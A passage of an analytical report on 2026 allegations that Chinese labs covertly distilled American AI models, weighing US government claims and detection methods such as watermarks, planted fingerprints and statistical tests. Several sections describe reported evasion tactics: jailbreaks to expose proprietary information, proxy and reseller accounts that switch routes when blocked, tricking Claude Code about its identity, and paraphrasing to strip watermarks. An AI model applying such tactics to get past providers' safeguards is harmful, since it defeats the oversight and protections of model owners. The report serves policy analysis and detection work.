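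A lab that owns the teacher can combine the two methods. The student makes its own attempts, and the teacher's token probabilities show where each attempt went wrong. In Alibaba's work on Qwen3, this raised a student's AIME score to 74.4 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent after ordinary training on the teacher's text. An outsider cannot do this through an API that returns only text, so the most efficient form of distillation is largely unavailable to anyone copying a closed model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes labs using related methods on their own models, for example to merge several specialised models into one.

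### Why benchmark scores can overstate the transfer

The smallest R1 student, with 4 per cent of its teacher's active parameters, reached 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing among four options yields 25 per cent, it scored 33.8 per cent, so its advantage over chance was only about a fifth of R1's. The MATH score alone therefore overstates how much of R1's ability the student gained.

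Part of the explanation is that reasoning habits transfer more easily than knowledge. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) summarises work by Lippmann and Yang, which found that a student learned more from artificial examples with a uniform style than from a stronger model's original traces. The style of a reasoning trace helps by itself because it gets the student to work in steps and check them. This helps much more when the student already has the relevant facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main ones, often do worse on questions that depend on recalling knowledge.

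Task selection adds to the problem, because distillers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check, and popular benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. Lambert says that Chinese labs also approach benchmarks differently from American ones, which makes them look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. Progress can also be uneven. Kimi K3 gained 13 points over its predecessor on a general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, but its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

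The White House made a similar argument in NSTM-4, writing that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" and do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, answered that this no longer consistently holds, and pointed to the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai was not among the three labs that Anthropic accused in February, so GLM is a doubtful example of a distilled model. NSTM-4's point also weakens the national security part of the government's own case, because distillation is a smaller threat if it produces models that mainly look good on tests than if it transfers the full ability. Such models would still do commercial harm by misleading customers.

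### What the Kimi K3 tests showed

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed K3 well below the leading American models and above GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks.

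| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: tasks (of 41) in which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| "The Last Ones": average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. In "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated corporate network with no defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

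The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that the results support the charge of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few good answers to such requests. A model trained on that set could match Claude at programming and general knowledge but fall behind on exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that no distiller could easily have reached through an API.

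The pattern fits this account, but it also fits others. Moonshot may have used its limited computing power on skills that customers pay for. K3 may also just have been behind by the usual amount. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier that month, found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It also reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps the institute had observed. A July model with a lag of four to seven months would match closed models released between December and March, before those jumps, so it would trail the current leaders badly with or without distillation.

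A more informative test would compare K3's results in fields where Claude refuses to answer with its results in equally difficult fields where Claude answers freely. If K3 did worse only in the fields Claude refuses, that would be some evidence of distillation, although Moonshot could have its own reasons for avoiding those fields. The July tests did not make this comparison or examine K3's training data. They are better evidence that any gain from distillation was limited, since Moonshot had not acquired the American models' full range of abilities by July.

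### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Officials and analysts who favour restrictions tend to call distillation central. In September, for example, US security agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop). People who train models professionally mostly consider it less important. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the Senate her view in April (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the most careful case that distillation matters.

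| Source | Judgement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung | "Essential" to the rise of Chinese models | Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 |
| CNAS | A significant strategic threat, of unmeasured size | Volume of tokens taken; persistence of the campaigns; remarks by Chinese engineers; China's thin data industry |
| Epoch AI | Saves several times the computing power, but probably not ten times | Published students of R1; Olmo 3; OpenAI's mini models |
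| Toner | A clear boost, but unlikely to be the sole or even the main factor | Company disclosures; the place of distillation in the training process |
| Lambert | Useful, not crucial, and becoming less important | Building open models; Anthropic's counts of exchanges |
| *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* | Far from the main driver | Training models at Zyphra; R1-Zero |

None of the sources in this table is quite neutral. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both distil other models in their own work, and the Zyphra researcher says so. They also know the process first-hand, and their claims about reinforcement learning agree with the published experiments. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says distillation and gaps in export controls together explain how close the Chinese labs are to US labs, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

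CNAS bases its argument about volume on Lambert's estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agentic work but still a guess. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert agrees that the estimated total could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. CNAS goes further and says that the total, even divided among the three accused labs, exceeds R1's fine-tuning set of 6.4 billion tokens "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each lab about 8 to 21 times that set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The split was also far from equal. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

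CNAS also argues that capable firms in a highly competitive market would not go to this trouble without gaining something. That is surely right, but the gain need not have been large. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's campaign would have cost about $5 million. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing for research and development at $141 million, so a modest improvement would have justified the expense. As Lambert points out, a lab that cannot buy enough chips can use a rival's API to rent more computing power, and getting a banned account is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

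Other evidence for a central role is weaker. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls distillation "clearly critical" to DeepSeek's success because the model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Lambert agrees that distillation can cause this behaviour, but it is weak evidence, like R1's other resemblances to OpenAI's models, and it shows little about how much ability the model gained. Remarks by Chinese insiders are stronger evidence. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

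Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful, although the group presents it as a weak guess. Its evidence is mixed. Distilling R1 cut the pretraining computation needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which is why Epoch AI distrusts single benchmarks. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

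Epoch AI does not convert its estimate into time, and Lambert doubts that anyone easily could. A rough conversion is still possible. Suppose that better algorithms and more chips together multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by ten each year. A lab that saves a factor $s$ then gains

$$12\times\log_{10}s\ \text{months}$$

which is just under 6 months for a threefold saving and a little over 8 for a fivefold one. This is about as large as the lag that remains. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On these assumptions, Chinese labs with no teacher at all might be roughly twice as far behind as they are.

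Cutting off American APIs probably couldn't achieve much more than that, because the labs would still have other sources of training data. They could distil one another's open models, which Lambert suspects are easier to learn from, or pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American labs do through firms such as Scale AI and Mercor. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese labs prefer to distil simply because people are slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

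The main argument on the other side is that gains compound. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a lab with a better model today can use it to generate data and do research for the next one. A saving of a few months might therefore grow over several generations. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation because they consider it easier to fix than most other ways Chinese labs draw on American technology, though they call its influence only "plausibly significant".

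Measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that training runs on that scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only the labs have the base models and the data.

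## What the US government alleged and how it can be tested

The US government made its accusation three times in 2026, more specifically each time. In April it described foreign campaigns without naming a company. In July it accused Moonshot of copying one American model, and in September three agencies named six companies and listed the models each had allegedly used. Officials published much less about the evidence for these accusations.

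### April: campaigns without names

On 23 April, Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information. He named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. According to Just Security, he referred to information in the government's possession as proof.

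Kratsios limited the charge by calling ordinary distillation legitimate and conceding that the copies, though cheaper, fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

He also complained that distillers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from their copies, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is easy to do because a training set built from a teacher's useful answers contains few refusals, so the student can learn a skill without learning when to withhold it. But a lab that trains a model without a teacher also decides what the model should refuse, so weak safeguards are poor evidence that a model was distilled.

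Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with AI companies, helping the companies coordinate against these campaigns, working with industry on best practices, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's contributors welcomed the speed of the response but were "underwhelmed" by its content.

The State Department then warned other governments about the alleged distillation in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so the names alone don't show that the department had its own evidence. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated NSTM-4 as the start of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

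### July: Kimi K3 and Fable 5

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models yet, and it can take in a million tokens at once. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' preferences, ran blind tests in which developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (programming the part of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But Moonshot said K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

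Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models, according to Quartz (2026), and that it switched between several means of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government got this information. He again defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing legitimate distillation from the kind he alleged could allow the government to act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

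In the same post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and probably using them in Thailand. This separate export-control charge is in slight tension with the distillation charge, because if Moonshot had more and better chips than outsiders assumed, those chips would explain some of K3's quality and less of it would be due to distillation.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said American watermarks had been found in Chinese systems. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. This was potentially the most useful claim made in July, because a watermark can be checked, but no public evidence came with it. It also fits the Fable accusation badly, because Anthropic didn't announce its text watermark until 14 August, and then as a feature of future Claude models. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How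 Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, so Bessent may have meant Gemini. In that case the watermarks would support a charge of copying Google, but not of copying Fable. He may also have used the word loosely, to mean telltale phrases or answers in which a Chinese model calls itself Claude.

### Whether Moonshot had time

The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 launched on 16 July, the last 15 of them consecutive. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it from all users on 12 June, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

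Pretraining a model of K3's size almost certainly takes longer than that, so Fable's answers can hardly have played a part in it. They could have gone into a late round of fine-tuning. Suppose Moonshot wanted a billion tokens and each connection to Fable returned 50 tokens a second. One connection would need about 231 days. A thousand connections at once would need

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000\text{ tokens}}{1{,}000\times 50\text{ tokens per second}}=20{,}000\text{ seconds}$$

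or about five and a half hours, and Anthropic has described a reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts. Training on the result would also be quick, since a billion tokens is less than one ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

A lab would have had to finish most of the preparation before Fable came out, including the prompts, the accounts and the software for filtering answers. But a lab that already had an internal platform like the alleged one could use it on a new teacher model almost immediately, much as MiniMax did by Anthropic's account, so the dates don't disprove Kratsios's allegation.

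They do limit how much of his claim can be true. In 18 days Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, or used Fable to grade K3's answers, but it could not have built K3 from Fable's answers. Moonshot attributes part of the improvement to two architectural changes it had already published, and says that these and other refinements made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The Arena result also suggests that K3 learned from more than Fable, because a model that only imitates another should rarely beat it in a blind comparison.

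### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied the charge. China's Commerce Ministry responded the following week, after Washington had threatened sanctions. According to DW, the ministry said the accusations "lack a factual basis" and accused the United States of double standards and typical "AI hegemonism". It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it promised "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests.

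In introducing its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed that the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are hard to reconcile, though the ministry could consistently say that companies in both countries use distillation without stealing.

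American companies do train on the outputs of Chinese models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) mentions an American lab that had used outputs from an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. But the Americans were complaining about the use of false accounts and resellers to collect outputs, and an American lab doesn't need either for Kimi K2.5, because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The charge of double standards would have more force if American companies were secretly querying closed Chinese models against their owners' rules, but the ministry gave no example of that.

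The ministry had a stronger case on the facts, because in July the US government was asking other countries and Moonshot's American customers to accept a serious accusation based on a social media post.

### September: six companies

The government published its fullest account of the allegations on 8 September in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American networks; and the FBI. It accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024.

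| Company | Period | American models allegedly distilled | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work, writing and agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 (GPT-4o) and K3 (Fable 5); software engineering and mathematics |
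| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models and three Gemini models | Reasoning and coding in its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding and agentic functions in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of training data |

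Anthropic had already accused the first four. According to the agencies, the companies gained access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and by sending requests through cloud providers and through aggregators that strip out information about the user. If a defender blocked one route, the software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to detect whether the teacher model's owner had begun to tamper with them.

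The agencies made a weaker claim about Beijing than much of the political rhetoric did. They wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the activity is different from directing it, and that the agencies hedged even the claim of awareness. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

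The agencies listed many models but explained little about how they compiled the lists. Their entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no log extracts and no count of exchanges for any model. Some details are also wrong or misplaced. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve models on the list existed. DeepSeek published updated versions of R1 and V3 later that year, so the agencies may have meant those and given the wrong period.

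Moonshot's list has oddities too. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have distilled without covert access because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download. Any single entry on the list, including Fable 5, is therefore weak evidence by itself. These slips don't show that the main charge is false, since somebody may have copied the names from a genuine record without tidying them.

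One doubt about Anthropic's February figures was that some of the 13 million exchanges might have come from MiniMax engineers using Claude to write software. In their entry for MiniMax, the agencies say that the company did use Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for internal development, and that it tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. Using a rival's coding assistant against its terms is a breach of contract, but it isn't distillation unless the company trains on the results. It is still unknown how many of the 13 million exchanges were for distillation and how many were only for writing software.

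It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the companies' own accounts. The agencies repeat that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and they describe prompts that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic had published both details in February. Other details, such as the sharing of subscriptions inside a Chinese firm or the checks it ran on the answers, are harder to get from an American company's logs. The NSA may have learned of these from intercepted messages, or the agencies may have had an informant. Either would be a good reason not to disclose sources, but outsiders still have no evidence to check.

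The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the final training run, so it leaves out a great deal, but the cost of queries is a small part of that. At $15 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, and DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 370 billion to double the total. The objection is stronger if "cost" means what American companies had spent on the models that produced the data.

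Finally, the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Scale shows how much effort the companies made, and presumably how useful they expected the answers to be, but not how much the answers helped. Anthropic, which had a better view of the traffic than most, was more careful. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them.

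### What account records can show

An accusation of covert distillation combines four claims that each need separate evidence: someone systematically collected a model's answers, that person worked for a particular lab, the lab trained a model on the answers, and the access broke the model owner's rules.

The teacher model's owner can use its logs to show that someone collected the model's outputs. Payment details, network addresses and shared timing patterns can then link accounts to one another, and sometimes to a person, as Anthropic says they did in February. Resellers and aggregators make those links harder to find.

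A model owner's logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the owner's servers. To show that a lab trained on the answer, an investigator needs the lab's training data, a witness, or some trace in the finished model. Outsiders are unlikely to see Moonshot's training data, so most research focuses on traces in the model.

### Watermarks

A language model often has two or more equally good ways to continue a sentence, and it normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice is determined by a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads just as well, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the method, which is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

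A simplified case shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose a passage contains 20 places where "shut" and "closed", or some similar pair, would do equally well, and that the key picks one word in each. Watermarked text matches the key in all 20. A person who has never seen the key would match each pick half the time, so the probability of matching all of them by luck is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

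If someone edits the passage until only 15 of the 20 match, the probability of at least 15 matching by chance rises to about 2 per cent. Longer passages give stronger evidence, but thorough rewriting removes it.

That tells an investigator about a text. A suspect model is harder to test, because its maker samples from it with ordinary random numbers and without the key. Some of the pattern could still survive, because the key uses only a few preceding words and favours the same continuation whenever those words recur. A student trained on enough of the teacher's text may learn that preference as if it were a feature of English. The trace would be faint, but an investigator can ask the model for as much text as the test needs. If the student followed the key in 52 per cent of its choices, instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance, it would match about 10,400 times in 20,000 independent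 choices. The probability of that happening by luck is less than one in 100 million.

The method is weakest for the skills that Chinese labs allegedly wanted most. Anthropic says its watermark can affect little in code beyond comments and other arbitrary wording, because code has to be exact. The same is true of arithmetic and many factual answers. A lab can also weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them.

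Anthropic's watermark also carries no information about a user or an organisation, so a trace of it in a Chinese model would show that Claude's text had reached the training set, but not who had obtained it. Only someone with the key can test for the watermark. Anthropic has said it will offer a detection service, which would let outsiders check passages of text without relying on the company's claims.

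### Planted fingerprints

The owner of a model can test for distillation by giving suspected distillers an answer that no other source contains, such as an invented name for a minor programming function, and later asking the suspect model the same question. Mapmakers used to catch copying in a similar way, by drawing streets that didn't exist and checking whether they appeared on rivals' maps.

If the owner picks the name at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones, a model that was not trained on the owner's outputs has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. With three independently chosen names, the chance of producing all three is at most 1 in a billion. The owner can also give different names to different groups of accounts. If a model later produced a name given to only one group, that would connect those accounts to the model's training. Neither a log nor a general watermark can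 make that connection, so this test comes closest to proving the whole accusation.

Planting answers has practical problems. A student model may not learn a planted answer that appears only once among millions, so the owner has to repeat it, which makes it easier to spot. The quality checks that the agencies described would catch some planted answers. The owner also has to be fairly sure of its suspects, because an ordinary customer who received the invented name would have a bug in their software. An owner that planted nothing in the answers it sold in early July cannot do so now.

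### Statistical comparison

Even if nobody has marked the teacher's text, an investigator can test whether the suspect model predicts that text unusually well. At each position in a set of the teacher's answers, the suspect assigns a probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. A model trained on those answers should assign higher probabilities than one that has never seen them. But any good model can predict an obvious sentence, so it is hard to decide how high the probabilities must be to suggest training on the teacher's answers.

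One solution is to rank the suspect against models that certainly never learned from the teacher. Suppose an investigator trains 49 such models and the suspect predicts the teacher's text better than every one of them. If the suspect also had nothing to do with the teacher, and is otherwise comparable, it is simply one of 50 similar models, and each is equally likely to come first. The chance that the suspect would do so is

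$$p=\frac{1+0}{49+1}=\frac{1}{50}=0.02$$

The zero is the number of comparison models that did at least as well as the suspect. If two had, $p$ would be 3/50, or 0.06. The p-value is the probability that an innocent suspect would rank this high, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. If 10 of 100 suspects were distilled, a test that caught all 10 at a threshold of 0.02 would also flag, on average, about two of the other 90, so roughly one accusation in six would be false.

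The threshold also matters when investigators test many pairs. The agencies listed 18 models for Moonshot. If Moonshot had used none of them, and an investigator ran 18 independent tests at 0.02 each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1-0.98^{18}\approx 0.30$$

More comparison models would allow a stricter threshold, but to reach 0.001 an investigator would have to train 999 of them.

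Chen and Du (2026) tried a test of this kind in *Poster*, a short conference paper. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their suspects were built from Llama-3.2-3B. They also trained 100 "shadow" models from the same Llama, 50 on the teacher's reasoning and 50 without the teacher, on reference answers to the same questions. The two groups show how distilled and independent models typically score.

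For each of 500 questions, Chen and Du measured how well the suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and asked which group of shadows it resembled more. Suppose that on one question the distilled shadows have an average log-probability of −0.8 and the independent ones −1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the suspect scores −0.9. With bell-shaped distributions, the log of the likelihood ratio is

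$$\lambda=\frac{(-0.9+1.2)^2-(-0.9+0.8)^2}{2\times 0.2^2}=1$$

which means that a score like the suspect's is about 2.7 times as likely from a distilled model as from an independent one. The test adds these values over all the questions and ranks the total against the totals of the independent shadows.

On a single question, the best measure scored a distilled model above an independent one only about 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Over all 500 questions, the two groups' scores did not overlap, and a threshold of 0.02 flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. The test worked even when the investigator could see only the suspect model's most likely token, without the probabilities. The evidence was weaker when Chen and Du trained suspects on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, and weaker still when a different model wrote the paraphrase. The test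 still flagged those suspects at a looser threshold of 0.05, though their scores fell in the gap between the two original groups.

These results show that the idea works in favourable conditions, but K3 would be much harder to test. It has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the Llama suspects, and training even a few dozen shadows at that scale would be very expensive. Only Moonshot could arrange for the shadows to start from the same base model as the suspect and go through the same training, as the method requires. Chen and Du list the cost and the matching procedure among their limitations. Another limitation is that the investigator must already know some of the questions in the suspect's training data.

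Another difficulty is that Chen and Du's independent shadows learned from reference answers, while the distilled ones learned from the teacher's reasoning. A real suspect that had not copied Claude might still have learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, its own reinforcement learning or paid experts, and any of these could bring it closer to Claude's way of working than training on reference answers would. A fair test of K3 would have to include comparison models trained in these ways, and it might not separate distilled from independent models as clearly as Chen and Du's test did.

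### Why descent does not prove covert access

Even if a test showed convincingly that K3 had learned from Claude's text, Moonshot could have obtained that text without making a forbidden query or even opening an account. People post their conversations with chatbots online, and Gudibande and colleagues built much of their 2023 training set from such posts. Programmers publish code that Claude helped to write, and researchers release datasets of model outputs. A lab can also train on an open model that somebody else distilled from Claude, and so pick up Claude's habits indirectly.

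Fable 5's short period of availability helps the accusers. In 18 days, only a limited amount of its text can have spread across the web, and even less can have entered other people's datasets. A strong trace in K3 that is specific to Fable would therefore be hard to explain as an accident. But Fable presumably shares many traits with older Claude models, whose text has circulated for years, so a test that couldn't distinguish Fable from Opus 4.1 would provide little evidence about what happened in July.

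Anthropic could supply much of the missing evidence by combining its logs with K3's public weights. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone), and anyone who has them can compute the probability K3 assigns to a given text. Anthropic could take 1,000 prompts from the suspected accounts, along with Fable's original answers, and have the same version of Fable answer each prompt again. The new answers would be just as typical of Fable, but Moonshot could not have trained K3 on them. If K3 had not been trained on the originals either, it should assign the original answer a higher probability than the new one for about 500 of the 1,000 prompts. If it did so for 560, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would be less than one in 10,000.

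This comparison needs no shadow models, and general similarity between Claude and K3 could not produce a positive result, because both sets of answers come from Fable. The comparison could miss real copying if Moonshot had paraphrased or discarded most of what it collected. To persuade anyone outside the government, Anthropic would also have to let an independent auditor see the logs and choose the prompts.

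## The open letter of July 2026 and the White House response

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Trump administration officials were reviving plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. They had considered four such measures in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese labs' models. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would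 have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left the White House, and K3 gave those who wanted restrictions a new argument. Axios relied on anonymous sources, but The Information had also reported, two days earlier, that officials discussed a ban in 2025, as Peers noted in *The Debate About Chinese Open-Source AI; Ellison’s Bad Day*. One of Axios' sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, namely procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

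### The economic case for open weights

On Friday 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), in his first post on X. The 25 signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also asked them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", without saying when a restriction would no longer be premature.

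The signatories first argued that open models widen access. A hospital or a small manufacturer can build on a downloaded model instead of training its own, and use expensive frontier models only for the few problems that need them. Price comparisons support this argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a signatory, cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. The average prices in Menlo's September survey imply a gap of about 80 per cent. The saving on a finished job may be smaller, because a weaker model can need more attempts and checking.

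Most of the cheap models are Chinese, which is more awkward for the signatories. In July, Axios called powerful American alternatives "limited at best", and Chinese models accounted for most of American enterprises' spending on open models. If their developers copied American models, some of the customers' savings come at the expense of the companies that were copied. But distillation probably has little direct effect on the price. Several hosts can usually offer the same downloaded model, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of running it, regardless of how its maker paid for the training. Distillation matters more if it makes a cheap model good enough to replace an expensive one.

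The coalition also argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. But if a rival can reproduce most of a new model's abilities within months and give the result away, the original developer has less time to recover its research costs and may invest less in the next model. Ramp's figures from July showed no fall in spending on Anthropic or OpenAI, so this damage was still hypothetical. Open models do not remove concentration either, since Kimi alone took well over half of the market for open models. Still, a customer can leave Moonshot more easily than Anthropic, because other companies can host Kimi.

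The signatories also argued that open weights give customers control over their data and protect them from dependence on one supplier. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks, whereas they could have kept running a model they had already downloaded. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the episode made the coalition's worry reasonable.

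Downloading a model may give a customer less control than this suggests. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each, so many businesses would have to rent the model from a cloud company anyway. They could switch cloud companies, but they would still depend on Moonshot for the next version.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted most of the letter's economic case but disagreed about safety. The signatories had written that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argued that open models let many more researchers look for weaknesses and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

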